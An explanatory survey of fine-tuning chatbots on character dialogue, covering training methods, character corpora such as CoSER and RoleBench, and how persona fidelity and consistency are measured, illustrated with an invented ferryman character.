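# Fine-tuning chatbots on character dialogue: effects on persona, style, diversity and general ability

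## What it means to fine-tune a chatbot on character dialogue

A role-playing chatbot is a program that talks as a particular character, such as a detective from a novel, a queen from history, or someone the user made up. It runs on a large language model, a neural network that takes in a text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To write a reply, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Most of these models are first trained to be polite, helpful assistants, and that manner does not suit every character. *The Oscars of AI Theater* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of a character who is the user's enemy, a role that a model plays worse the more helpful it is.

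Fine-tuning is one way to change a chatbot's manner by continuing the model's training on a smaller, chosen body of text. Here the text is a character corpus, a set of dialogues in which a named character gives each reply. It usually comes with a written profile of who the character is and how they talk. The starting model is the model before fine-tuning.

"Character training" can also mean shaping an assistant's own personality. The RLHF Book's *Product, UX, and Model Character* uses the phrase this way, with the example of Anthropic training Claude 3 towards curiosity and open-mindedness. Such an assistant keeps one personality, whereas a role-playing model has to take on whichever character the profile describes.

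### Prompting, retrieval and training

The cheapest way to get a character is to describe it in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it replies. Li, Leng and colleagues (2023), in *ChatHaruhi*, a project to imitate characters from anime, television and novels, wrote this as a formula:

$$a = \operatorname{argmax}_{a'} P(a' \mid s_R, q, \Theta)$$

Here *q* is the user's message, *s<sub>R</sub>* is the instruction to play character *R*, and Θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. The chatbot gives the answer *a* that is most probable given all three. The method's weakness is that any information about the character missing from the prompt must already be stored in Θ, so the imitation fails if the training data included little of the series. The project also found that telling a model to know everything the character knows does little to prevent invented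 facts, and that the starting model's own way of talking remains noticeable.

Retrieval adds material. The developer stores scenes from the original work, and a search finds those most relevant to each message:

$$a = \operatorname{argmax}_{a'} P(a' \mid s_R, D(q,R), q, H, \Theta)$$

*D(q,R)* is the set of retrieved scenes and *H* is the conversation so far. ChatHaruhi used a second model to turn each scene into a vector, then retrieved the scenes whose vectors were closest to that of the user's message, up to about 1,500 tokens. With suitable scenes, the system could imitate even a television army commander about whom ChatGPT knew little. However, it still showed the assistant's habits. Models trained on human feedback tend to avoid repeating text from the prompt, so the developers had to tell the chatbot that it could reuse a character's famous lines.

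Both methods leave Θ unchanged, but training on a character corpus changes it, so Chen and colleagues divide the field into "parameter-frozen" and "parameter-tuning" methods. The early evidence for tuning was mixed. Li, Leng and colleagues noted that a fine-tuned model can pick up a character's tone if it has enough data, but many minor characters have too few lines to train on. Their fine-tuned chatbots also invented more facts in a preliminary experiment.

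A fine-tuned model is usually still given a profile, and it may use retrieval as well. In *RoleLLM*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2023) found that a short description with some catchphrases worked better than retrieved dialogue for telling a fine-tuned model whom to play, and took up less of the prompt. Their retrieved dialogue came from sparse, noisy film scripts, though, so retrieval from cleaner sources may do better. Newer systems often train with both a profile and retrieved text. In *PsyMem* (2025), the model learns to reply from a profile, retrieved memories, the dialogue history and the current message. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model trained on roughly 80,000 dialogues from more than a thousand characters, with excerpts of each character's past lines in the prompt. Because the model was trained with such excerpts, a user can add a new character without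 further training by uploading a few of its dialogues.

### One training record and its loss

The basic method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to predict example replies token by token. A corpus for SFT consists of many records like this invented one:

| Part of the record | Content | Counts in the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Hob Tarrant, 58, ferryman on a tidal river in the 1890s. His younger brother smuggles brandy and Hob protects him. Distrusts officials. Speaks in short sentences and says "sir" only to people he dislikes. | No |
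| Scene | The landing stage, the morning after a night of thick fog. A customs officer has come to ask questions. | No |
| Conversation so far | The officer asks whether the ferry ran last night. Hob answers that it runs every night. The officer asks who crossed after ten. | No |
| Target reply | "Fog crossed, sir. I took its penny and asked no name." | Yes |

Call the profile and scene *s*, the conversation *x*, and the tokens of the target reply *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y<sub>T</sub>*. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

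$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid s, x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

where θ again means the model's parameters. At each position the model reads the profile, the conversation and the part of Hob's reply that comes before, and it gives a probability for the token that really comes next. High probability means low loss. Suppose the starting model expects some courteous opening and gives "Fog" a probability of 0.001. That token alone then adds 6.9 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.2, it adds 1.6.

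The sum includes only the character's tokens. The model reads the officer's questions but isn't trained to produce them. Wang and colleagues trained this way, putting the profile in front of the input and computing the loss on the reply and its special tokens. One such token marks the end of a reply, so the model also learns when to stop. Developers differ on whether to train on earlier replies as well. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which concerns an ordinary assistant, describes both common choices. One version of the model learns from every assistant turn in a conversation, and the other learns only from the last. Under the first scheme, Hob's remark that the ferry runs every night would count toward the loss too.

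The loss rewards giving high probability to the exact words in the corpus. It doesn't measure whether a reply is in character. "Couldn't see my own hand, sir" would suit Hob as well as the recorded reply, but it earns no credit on this record. The ideal outcome of SFT is a model whose replies follow the same distribution as the corpus, including any flaws.

The formula also limits how much the profile matters. Averaged over a corpus, the most that reading the profile can lower the loss is the conditional mutual information

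$$I(\text{reply};\ \text{profile} \mid \text{conversation})$$

or, in words, how much the profile tells about the reply that the conversation does not tell already. If most lines in a corpus could come from anybody, that quantity is close to zero, and training gives the model almost no reason to tell one character from another. Long conversations have a similar effect, since Hob's earlier lines already give away how Hob talks.

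### How much of the model changes

Full-parameter training adjusts every number in the model. For a model with billions of parameters, this takes a lot of memory, and each trained version is another complete copy to store. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) needs less memory and storage. It freezes each original weight matrix *W* and adds a product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with *W + BA*, and trains only *B* and *A*. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 16, *B* and *A* together hold 131,072, less than one percent as many. A developer can keep one starting model and swap in a small add-on for each character or group of characters. However, LoRA restricts the form that the change to each matrix can take.

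### Training beyond imitation

During SFT the model always continues text that somebody else wrote, but in use it continues its own, so a small error early in a reply can lead to more errors later. Several other methods, usually applied after a round of SFT, address this problem or the fact that the SFT loss doesn't measure quality.

Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one marked better and one worse, and makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs directly, without a separate scoring model. Models can generate the pairs without human raters. The newsletter Interconnects describes a project in which the better reply came from a strong model that had read a description of the wanted personality, and the worse one came from the model in training, which had not read it. The datasets can be small.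 *PersonaArena* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on 1,228 supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples and then 665 preference pairs.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scoring model or a fixed rule grades them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Rejection sampling is a simpler related method. In the version that *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory* (2025) compares with other methods, the model writes five candidate replies, the developer keeps one, and SFT continues on that reply.

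On-policy distillation also starts from replies written by the model being trained, called the student. A teacher model then gives its own probabilities for each token in those replies, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student therefore gets feedback on every token instead of one grade for the whole reply.

### From speaker vectors to written profiles

This line of work began with the problem of inconsistency. Neural chatbots of the mid-2010s learned from many people's conversations at once and answered as a blend of them. *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2016) shows one that gave its location as Los Angeles, Madrid and England in answer to three similar questions. Li and colleagues gave each speaker a vector, learned from that speaker's lines, which the network took as input at every step of a reply. They trained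 one version on Twitter conversations and another on tens of millions of lines of film subtitles, then adapted the second to 13 main characters from *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory* using 69,565 turns of dialogue. The speaker vectors cut perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better) on the television data from 27.3 to 25.4. Human judges compared the Twitter version with a model that had no speaker vectors and, excluding ties, found it more consistent in 56.7% of cases. Li and colleagues called the gains "not spectacular".

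A speaker vector is hard to interpret, and creating one for a new character requires new dialogue. *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018) replaced the vector with plain sentences describing the character. Crowdworkers were paid to write 1,155 short personas and chat in those roles, producing the Persona-Chat dataset of 162,064 utterances. One of the paper's models received the persona followed by the conversation and was trained to minimize the negative log probability of the reply. This is the same method as in the Hob Tarrant record, at a much smaller scale.

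In 2023, researchers began fine-tuning large language models to play recognisable characters. *Character-LLM* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained a separate copy of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, for each of nine figures, including Beethoven, Cleopatra and Voldemort. Each copy learned from about 1,600 scenes, which GPT-3.5 wrote from the figure's biography. *Character-LLM* used separate copies because knowledge from one role might otherwise leak into another, and deliberately overfitted each copy to its scenes after finding that this gave better replies. *ChatHaruhi* gathered 54,726 dialogues for 32 characters, more than half of them machine-written. Unlike *Character-LLM*, *RoleLLM* used LoRA to train one model to play many characters, with a dataset of 100 roles and 168,093 samples.

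In the RoleLLM results, the measured gain from character dialogue depends heavily on the baseline. The English model scored 36.2 on a measure of word overlap with reference answers, against 16.9 for plain LLaMA, which had never learned to follow instructions. Alpaca, the same LLaMA model after ordinary instruction training, scored 28.8, so much of the gain had little to do with characters. *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory* starts from models without assistant training, because the finished versions may already have learned from large amounts of unknown role-play data. Comparing a finished assistant before and after fine-tuning can therefore understate the effect of character dialogue.

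### Who trains such models today

Academic groups publish most of the detailed experiments, but companies run the services. Character.AI, the best-known English-language role-play platform, said in *Post-training image models for fandom* (2026) that it further trains open models "across our stack, including chat". The company announced a bankruptcy filing in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), citing legal, regulatory and operational trouble. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a buyer has since bid more than $32 million for the platform and its models, and a court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026. A competitor, CHAI, lists SFT, DPO and LoRA among its methods in *Applied Research*. In China, MiniMax trains role-play models for its companion apps, and the video company Kuaishou has trained models to speak for characters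 in games, as some game studios do.

### Four outcomes to keep apart

People who say that fine-tuning made a chatbot "better at playing Hob" may mean any of four things.

**Character fidelity** is how closely replies match what Hob would know, think, decide and say. One part of it is persona consistency, which means not contradicting his profile or his earlier replies.

**Style** is how Hob speaks. "My brother crossed, sir. Brandy in the boat" matches his style, with its short sentences and hostile "sir", but it fails badly on fidelity because Hob would never give his brother away. Character.AI offers style as a separate setting. Its announcement *introducing PipSqueak 3, ShortSqueak, and (c.ai) lite* (2026) presents one chat style for general role-play and another for brief, casual replies.

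**Diversity** covers two quantities that can change independently. Within-character diversity is how much Hob's replies vary when the officer asks the same question twenty times. Between-character difference is how much the reply depends on whether Hob or a bishop is answering. Persona collapse occurs when characters with different profiles lose their differences, and it can happen even if the model never repeats a sentence.

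**General ability** is performance on tasks unrelated to the role, such as following instructions, reasoning and calling software tools. It can seem to conflict with fidelity to a character. Shao and colleagues deliberately trained their characters to respond with confusion to questions from outside their own time, since an ancient Roman should not be able to write Python. That confusion is correct in the role, and is a problem only if the model also can't write Python outside it. Such a loss hardly mattered when each character had its own copy of the model, because no one needed the Caesar model for anything else. It matters a good deal to a company that wants a single model to play thousands of characters and also do other work.

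## Where character dialogue comes from and what it teaches

Supervised fine-tuning makes a model's replies more like those in its training data. Developers have extracted these replies from novels and scripts, had a stronger model write them, or recruited people to play the characters. The source affects how long the replies are, how distinctive the characters sound and how closely the conversations resemble a chat with a real user.

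### Dialogue taken from books

Novels contain a great deal of dialogue by people who know how to write characters, but a developer has to find it, match each line to its speaker and add enough context for the line to make sense. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this largely by hand for *Large Language Models Meet Harry Potter*. Four fans extracted Harry's conversations from the English and Chinese editions. The training set has 1,042 dialogues, with an average of 13.8 turns and up to 20 speakers. Each record contains the conversation, a summary of the scene and facts about the speakers.

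Those facts change as the story goes on. For 113 characters, the annotators recorded 13 attributes, such as age, belongings and known spells, and 12 kinds of relation with Harry, chapter by chapter. Harry's affection for Ron, on a scale from -10 to 10, is 1 when they meet on the train and 7 by the sixth book. In the fourth book the boys quarrel, so Harry should be reluctant when Hermione suggests asking Ron along for a butterbeer. ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote replies in which the boys were still good friends, even when the prompt included extensive context.

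The small models that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned made little use of the notes. Annotators ranked the replies of eight systems to each test question. With the notes, a fine-tuned Alpaca ranked first for relevance to the scene in 4.0% of cases, up from 2.0% without them, but stayed at 1.5% for relevance to Harry's relationships. ChatGPT, which was given the notes only in its prompt, rose from 32.9% to 49.0% on relationships.

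Hand annotation doesn't scale well. *CoSER* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) automated the process and collected 17,966 characters from 771 books on a Goodreads list of the best books ever. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet processed each book in chunks, extracting plots, conversations, settings and each character's motivation in the scene. Language models then merged the different names for each character and wrote a profile from everything collected. The dataset has 29,798 conversations, with an average of 13.2 utterances each.

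A message in CoSER can contain speech, physical actions in round brackets, and thoughts in square brackets that the other characters cannot see. The speech always comes from the book, but the extracting model could infer actions and thoughts from context. The corpus is therefore partly machine-written, even though it is promoted mainly for its authenticity. *OSPD* (2026), a later training method, kept only 8,932 of CoSER's 17,966 characters after removing those with thin profiles or fewer than five multi-turn dialogues.

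### What training on CoSER achieved

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 Instruct on 90% of the books, leaving out the last tenth of each one. Each conversation yields one training record per character, including minor characters with almost no profile, and the loss is computed only on that character's messages. To prepare the model for different kinds of prompt, they varied the wording and layout of the instructions. For the same reason, the other characters' profiles, the plot summary and the inner thoughts each appeared in only half of the records. The role-play data came to about 100 million tokens, and they mixed in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data to protect general ability. Training ran for eight epochs (passes through the data).

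In the test, a model plays every character in a scene for up to 20 turns. GPT-4o then looks for flaws, such as a character who lacks goals or departs from the original conversation, and subtracts points according to their severity. The final score averages four dimensions, including character fidelity. Half of the 200 test scenes come from the held-out endings of books used in training, and half from other books.

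| Model | Books used in training | Other books |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.76 | 54.22 |
| CoSER 8B | 56.12 | 56.77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.05 | 56.94 |
| CoSER 70B | 57.37 | 60.75 |
| GPT-4o | 58.54 | 60.46 |

All the models scored higher on books outside the CoSER training set, including GPT-4o, which had no CoSER training, so those scenes were probably easier. It is fairer to compare each CoSER model with its own starting model. The 8B model gained 4.4 points on books in the training set and 2.6 on the others, while the 70B model gained 3.3 and 3.8. Scores varied by around a point between runs, so these results don't clearly show that the benefit is limited to books in the training set.

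Human raters also scored the 8B model higher after training, at 4.6 out of 10 compared with 3.6 before. They gave CoSER 70B 6.8, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 6.2 and GPT-4o at 5.0, but they didn't rate the untrained 70B Llama, so this result doesn't show how much the corpus helped. Training on the inner thoughts also seems to help, since a 70B model trained without them scored 56.0 overall, compared with 59.1 for the full version.

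The improvement can be modest. In a sample scene from *ACTOR* (2026), CoSER 8B does not repeat itself as an untrained Qwen model does, but it soon drifts into general reassurance. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) went beyond imitation in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, using scenes from the corpus for reinforcement learning with a model judge. This raised Qwen3-8B's score on the CoSER test from 0.435 to 0.541, still below GPT-5.4's 0.659.

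### Replies written by a stronger model

RoleBench, the dataset Wang and colleagues built for *RoleLLM*, has a much simpler format, with one instruction and one reply per sample. A prompted GPT model played 100 roles from film and television scripts and answered general instructions in each role's voice. This produced 147,609 samples from 2,979 instructions, or about fifty replies to each. A second method added 20,484 questions and answers about the roles' own lives. Their speaking style is less distinct because the prompts that produced them contained fewer examples of how the role talks.

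When many roles answer the same instruction, the model has to use the profile to predict each reply, because nothing in the question identifies the speaker and there are no earlier lines to copy. This is an advantage over book dialogue.

The disadvantage of machine-written dialogue is that the model learns another model's version of the character. *CharacterCraft* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls such dialogue formulaic and dull. In its example, Harry asks whether a spell will work on a dragon, and a machine-written Hermione recommends a precise incantation and properly aligned wands, which almost any careful wizard could have said. RoleBench's own test can't detect this problem because it measures word overlap with the reference replies (*Beware of Your Po!*, 2025). A model therefore scores well by sounding like the GPT model that wrote them.

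Machine-written corpora are easy to extend. *RoleMRC* (2025) has 10,200 role profiles and 37,900 instructions. Some of its tasks give the character a passage and a question, which it should refuse to answer if the answer isn't in the passage or is beyond the role's abilities. In the OpenCharacter dataset, both the characters and their replies are synthetic.

Book dialogue is probably better written than synthetic dialogue, but *CoSER*, by Wang and colleagues, offers little evidence that it makes better training data at the same size. A model judge gave the book dialogues 85.1 and GPT-4o's versions of the same scenes 76.2. However, Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.3 after fine-tuning on 200 book conversations and 54.7 after fine-tuning on 200 of GPT-4o's. *CoSER* presents this as support for authentic data, but a gap of 0.6 points on 100 test scenes is too small to show much. It also points out that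 Higgs-Llama-3-70B, which was trained on synthetic dialogue, scored below Llama 3.1 70B. That comparison is weak too, since Higgs builds on the earlier Llama 3.

### People playing the part

In the third kind of corpus, one person plays the character and another chats with them. Persona-Chat was an early example. A more recent one is CharacterGLM, a Chinese corpus with 250 characters and 1,034 conversations, according to Yin and colleagues. Its conversations average about 32 utterances, more than twice as many as those in CoSER. Both people are writing a chat, so the format is close to how people use a role-playing bot. The quality depends on how well the participants know and play their roles. These corpora stay small because human writers are expensive.

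There is less evidence on the habits models learn from human role-play. *BEYOND DIALOGUE* (Yu, Yu et al., 2024) tested CharacterGLM, and a model judge classified only 16% of its dialogues as human and 26% as coherent. Qwen2-7B, without further training, reached 48% and 99%. However, CharacterGLM is an older model with six billion parameters, so its age may explain more of the gap than its training data.

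| Corpus | Who wrote the replies | Characters | Size | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter Dialogue | A novelist | Harry, with notes on 113 characters | 1,042 training dialogues | 13.8 turns on average, with scene and relationships |
| CoSER | Novelists, with some machine-written thoughts and actions | 17,966 | 29,798 dialogues | 13.2 utterances on average, with profile, scene and motivation |
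| RoleBench | A prompted GPT model | 100 | 168,093 samples | One instruction, one reply |
| RoleMRC | Language models | 10,200 profiles | 37,900 instructions | Chats, reading tasks and layered instructions |
| CharacterGLM | People playing roles | 250 | 1,034 dialogues | About 32 utterances on average |

### Traits that the scene never shows

A profile usually summarises a character across a whole book, but a training record covers a single scene. In an example from Yu and colleagues, Hermione's profile lists four styles of speech, but the dialogue mostly shows two, bookish and encouraging. They checked 800 scenarios from the Harry Potter corpus and found that 83.2% of the dialogues differed from the profile on at least one dimension, such as character or speaking style.

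In his profile, Hob Tarrant, the ferryman from the earlier example, protects his smuggler brother, distrusts officials, speaks in short sentences and says "sir" only to people he dislikes. Suppose the corpus contains a scene where his niece steps off the ferry, and the target reply is "Mind the third plank, love. It's rotten." This reply shows only one of the four traits, the short sentences. If most records look like this, the model can reach almost as low a loss without using the other three.

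Other scenes may contradict the profile. Suppose Hob gives a long, rambling toast at a wedding. After "To the bride", a model that follows the profile might predict a full stop and give the next word in the corpus, "and", a probability of only 0.05. That token adds 3.0 to the loss. If the model learns to predict a longer sentence and raises the probability to 0.5, the token adds only 0.7. On this record, the model lowers its loss by disregarding the profile's description of Hob's speech.

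Yu and colleagues address this by fitting the profile to each scene. GPT-4o compares the dialogue with the profile on five dimensions: character, style, emotion, relationship and personality. The developers then delete traits that the dialogue doesn't show and add the emotions and relationships that it does. For the scene with the niece, Hob's profile might describe only a calm ferryman who speaks briefly and is fond of her. Kuaishou also filters out unused profile items when it prepares training data. Yu and colleagues also trained the model on exercises in which it has to explain which sentences reveal which traits.

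The experiment used 3,552 dialogues from 123 novels and scripts. The table gives the results for Qwen2-7B. The middle column is the share of test dialogues that passed a threshold on all five dimensions, as judged by GPT-4o. The last column is how often human annotators preferred the model to GPT-4o.

| Further training | Fits the profile | Preferred to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 38.3% |
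| Full profiles and everyday chat | 38.0% | 64.0% |
| Trimmed profiles and everyday chat | 44.7% | 67.3% |
| Trimmed profiles, everyday chat and trait exercises | 56.3% | 71.0% |

Training on character dialogue with full profiles barely improved adherence to the profile. Trimming the profiles added 6.7 points for Qwen and 9.0 for Mistral-Nemo. Each figure has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so Qwen's gain alone is only suggestive, but the gain for Mistral-Nemo supports it. The exercises added another 11.7 points for Qwen and 3.7 for Mistral-Nemo. Some of this gain may arise because the exercises train the models to make the same judgments that GPT-4o later makes when it scores the dialogues. Claude 3 Opus gave comparable results as an alternative judge, so the gain is less likely to reflect only GPT-4o's preferences.

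Most of the improvement in human preferences, by contrast, came from the first round of training, before any trimming. Nine tenths of the data in that round was everyday chat, so the annotators may have been responding to more natural conversation in general rather than to better characters.

Trimming may also have a drawback that this experiment couldn't detect. People know when to hide a trait, and a model has some chance to learn this from full profiles. Hob, for example, says "sir" to the customs officer but not to his niece. If every trait in a training profile shows up in the dialogue, the model may learn to display every trait it is given. A user who then supplies Hob's full profile might get a character who mentions his brother and grumbles about officials in every conversation. Such a model would score well on Yu and colleagues' measures of character and style, which count how many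 of the listed traits a judge can recognise.

A profile can also be wrong for a particular point in the story. CoSER's profiles cover the character's whole arc, so a record from an early chapter may describe the character as they are later in the book. The chapter-by-chapter notes in the Harry Potter corpus address this but take much more labour to produce. CoSER instead supplies each character's motivation in the scene. When Wang and colleagues removed the motivations from the test prompts, Llama 3.1 70B's score fell by 3.0 points and CoSER 70B's by 1.4, while CoSER 8B's did not fall. The CoSER models had been trained on many records without motivations, which may be why removing them had less effect.

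### Literary speech and everyday speech

Characters in a novel talk to each other. Yin and colleagues quote a book dialogue in which Harry tells Hermione that he isn't coming back because he must finish what Dumbledore started. A chatbot user is more likely to ask, "What's your favorite spell, Hermione?" This difference can also affect test scores. When Yin and colleagues rewrote 400 plainly worded RoleBench questions in the style of the source novels, the scores of six models changed by between 1% and 9%, some rising and others falling.

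The CharacterCraft corpus has 21,392 Chinese dialogues for 369 characters. It keeps each character's replies as they appear in the novel but replaces the other speaker's lines with versions closer to real use. GPT-4o first uses the surrounding passage to write a short explanation of each line. Then, without seeing the other speaker's original line, the model writes what an ordinary user might have typed, based on the explanations, the character's replies and the queries it has already rewritten. For example, a customs officer's "You will account to me for every soul who crossed after ten" might become "Who crossed after ten last night?"

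Yin and colleagues measured the effect of the rewriting with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence between the corpus's queries and a set of real Chinese conversations fell by about a quarter, from 0.73 to 0.55. Annotators who checked 100 dialogues by hand found that the new queries suited a user's way of talking in 90% of cases.

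Training on the finished corpus still made the model worse at role-play by Yin and colleagues' measure. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 6.96 to 6.70 out of 9, and its average reply length dropped from 73 to 27, close to the corpus average of 30. This isn't surprising, since the model was learning to predict lines from a novel. Yin and colleagues argue that such lines are written to serve the plot and not to entertain the other speaker, whereas a chatbot's replies should give the user something to respond to. When the model retrieved the same dialogues as examples instead of training on them, its score rose to 7.23.

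Wang and colleagues noticed the same habit in the CoSER models, which tended to give brief, conversational answers in personality interviews or decline the question, so they had to add an instruction asking for honest and detailed responses.

Judges differ on whether short replies are a fault. Yin and colleagues also tested Yu and colleagues' released model, and GPT-4o, as judge, gave it 6.65, compared with 6.93 for its starting model. But in Yu and colleagues' own test, human annotators preferred the fully trained Qwen2-7B to GPT-4o in 71% of comparisons and found its conversation more natural. The two tests differ in several ways, but reply length probably explains part of the disagreement, because a short reply can sound more human while giving a judge less evidence of personality to score.

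### Characters the model already knows

Famous characters make it hard to tell what fine-tuning has taught a model. Hermione probably appears many times in a starting model's pretraining data, in the novels or in articles and fan discussions, so a good imitation of her may come from memory and owe little to the profile or the character corpus. This also limits what the CoSER result on "other books" can show. Those books were absent from the fine-tuning data, but they come from the same list of famous titles, so Llama's pretraining data probably covered many of them. When CoSER 70B played Lysa Arryn from *A Storm of Swords*, it produced one of her best-known lines, which is at least as much a sign of recall as of acting.

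Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this by building their Harry Potter test from questions that nobody answers in the books, so a model can't take the answers from the original text. ChatGPT and GPT-4 proposed replies, and annotators chose the best or wrote their own. Many of the reference replies began as ChatGPT's own output, which gives ChatGPT an advantage on measures of word overlap.

*A Persona Dialogue Dataset of Lesser-Known Characters* (Uehara and Inaba, 2025) instead uses obscure novels from Shosetsuka ni Naro, a Japanese site where amateurs publish serial fiction. In the first ten chapters of each novel, crowdworkers marked the dialogue and every sentence that describes a character. The corpus has 5,137 dialogues for 608 characters from 96 novels, 61 of which have no Wikipedia article. Deciding what belonged in a profile was difficult, and even after a round of corrections, annotators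 marked exactly the same text in only 38% of cases. GPT-4 then rewrote the descriptions in the first person and the character's own voice, so these profiles also show how the character talks.

Uehara and Inaba fine-tuned two open models with a memory-saving form of LoRA and tested them on characters from the training set and on new ones. They ran each test with and without the profile. In both conditions, the prompt could also include up to five examples of the character's past dialogue. These are the results for the Llama model on new characters, with a model judge scoring from 1 to 5 how well the replies reflect the profile:

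| | Without profile | With profile | Gain from profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3.32 | 4.12 | 0.80 |
| After fine-tuning | 4.35 | 4.44 | 0.09 |

Fine-tuning clearly improved the replies, and memory of a famous book is unlikely to explain the improvement. With the profile in the prompt, the score for speaking style also rose from 3.79 to 4.25. The profile made much more difference to the judge's scores before fine-tuning than after it, which doesn't support Uehara and Inaba's conclusion that fine-tuning teaches a model to use a profile. Human raters compared the fine-tuned model's replies with and without the profile on 100 dialogues with new characters. They judged that the version with the profile reflected the character better in 37% of cases, and the version without it in 34%.

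More likely, the fine-tuned model learned to infer a character from the example dialogues, so the profile added little. If so, the test is less informative about a character the user has just invented, who has a profile but no past dialogue to retrieve.

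## Staying in character and how fine-tuning affects it

In Uehara and Inaba's test, a judge gave each reply one score for how well it reflected the character. That score combines several abilities, and a chatbot may have some without the others. It may match Hob Tarrant's temper but get his facts wrong, or protect his brother for twenty turns and give him away in the twenty-first. Character fidelity has at least four parts: what the character knows, what sort of person they are, what they decide to do, and whether the chatbot sustains all this through a long conversation.

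### Knowing too much

A model playing a medieval knight has to respond as if it doesn't know what an aeroplane is. This is harder than showing the knowledge of tobacco ash needed to play Sherlock Holmes, because the model's training data includes plenty about aeroplanes and its assistant training rewarded it for answering questions.

*CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines where models fail to stay in character. Its questions cover 40 real and fictional characters from English-speaking countries, Spain, China, South Korea and Indonesia. Some concern modern things that a historical character could not know, and others concern people or things from outside the character's world. Each model faced two kinds of question in separate runs. One kind asks whether the character knows of the thing, and the right answer is no. The other asks for a fact about it and offers five answers, and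 the right choice is to decline. For example, a model playing a knight should deny knowing of aeroplanes in one run and decline to say who flew the first one in the other.

| Model | Denies knowing of it | Declines the factual question | Denies knowing, then answers anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% | 33.6% |
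| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 37.5% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.8% | 41.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 59.5% | 24.7% |

For all six models, the failure in the last column was more common than failing both questions. The models could usually state the limits of the character's knowledge but often didn't stay within them.

Han and colleagues also checked whether the models had the facts they revealed. When a model playing one character gave a true fact about someone from another world, they asked it for the same fact while it played that other person. Five of the six models were right again in 78% to 100% of cases. These percentages exclude every case where the model chose a wrong answer, and only 60 of GPT-4o's cases qualified. Still, they suggest that the models had the knowledge and failed to withhold it.

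The multiple-choice format probably makes the problem look worse than it would be in conversation, where the knight could ask what an aeroplane is. All six models are general-purpose, so the results don't show whether character training helps. Han and colleagues suggest fine-tuning as one possible remedy but did not test it.

### Personality and decisions

A personality is hardest for a model to play when it conflicts with an assistant's good manners. In an example from *OSPD*, a model fine-tuned on character dialogue plays Sherlock Holmes, and somebody asks him whether he ever feels lonely. He replies that he sometimes does, and that this is natural for anyone. The reply is kind and sensible, but it doesn't sound like Holmes.

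A character's decisions depend on their history as well as their temperament. One test scene in *ACTOR* has no names but is recognisably from the end of *A Christmas Carol*. A clerk arrives late for work, and his employer, once cold and dismissive of the poor, pretends to be stern. Given four possible actions, an untuned Qwen2.5-7B chose to punish the clerk. That would suit Scrooge at the start of the book, but by this point he has reformed, and he raises the clerk's salary.

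### Consistency over many turns

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a simulated patient with depression who turns cheerful after a single exchange. To measure such drift, they use a model judge *J*(*x*, *y*), which returns 1 if the reply *y* is consistent with the text *x* and 0 if it isn't. For a profile *P* and replies *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r<sub>T</sub>*, consistency with the profile is the share of replies that pass:

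$$C_{\text{profile}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

A character can also contradict something they said earlier that the profile never mentions. Suppose Hob says at turn 5 that his boat carries one lantern and at turn 20 that it carries two. His profile has nothing about lanterns, so both replies pass the first measure. The second measure compares each reply with every earlier one:

$$C_{\text{lines}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

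Because the score is a minimum, a single contradiction is enough to fail a reply. A third measure detects gradual change. After each turn, a model uses the conversation so far to answer a fixed set of questions about the character. The score is the share of answers that match those derived from the profile. If a patient with social anxiety starts to look forward to parties, the answer to a question about crowds will change, even if no single line openly contradicts the profile.

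Abdulhai and colleagues then used these measures as the reward in reinforcement learning and cut inconsistency by more than 55%. Some of that improvement was to be expected, since the model was trained on the same kind of score used to evaluate it. The first two measures can also give a high score to a dull character as well as a steady one, because a Hob who answers "Couldn't say, sir" to everything never contradicts himself.

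### Turning fidelity into a number

The oldest automatic method, used by the translation measure BLEU and the summarisation measure ROUGE, counts how many words or phrases a reply shares with a reference reply. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaEval*, explain that researchers have moved away from these measures because many different replies can be right in role-play. The reference reply in the Hob Tarrant record is "Fog crossed, sir. I took its penny and asked no name." The equally suitable "Couldn't see my own hand, sir" shares only one word with it, while "I crossed the fog, sir, and took its name and no penny" shares nearly all its words but makes no sense.

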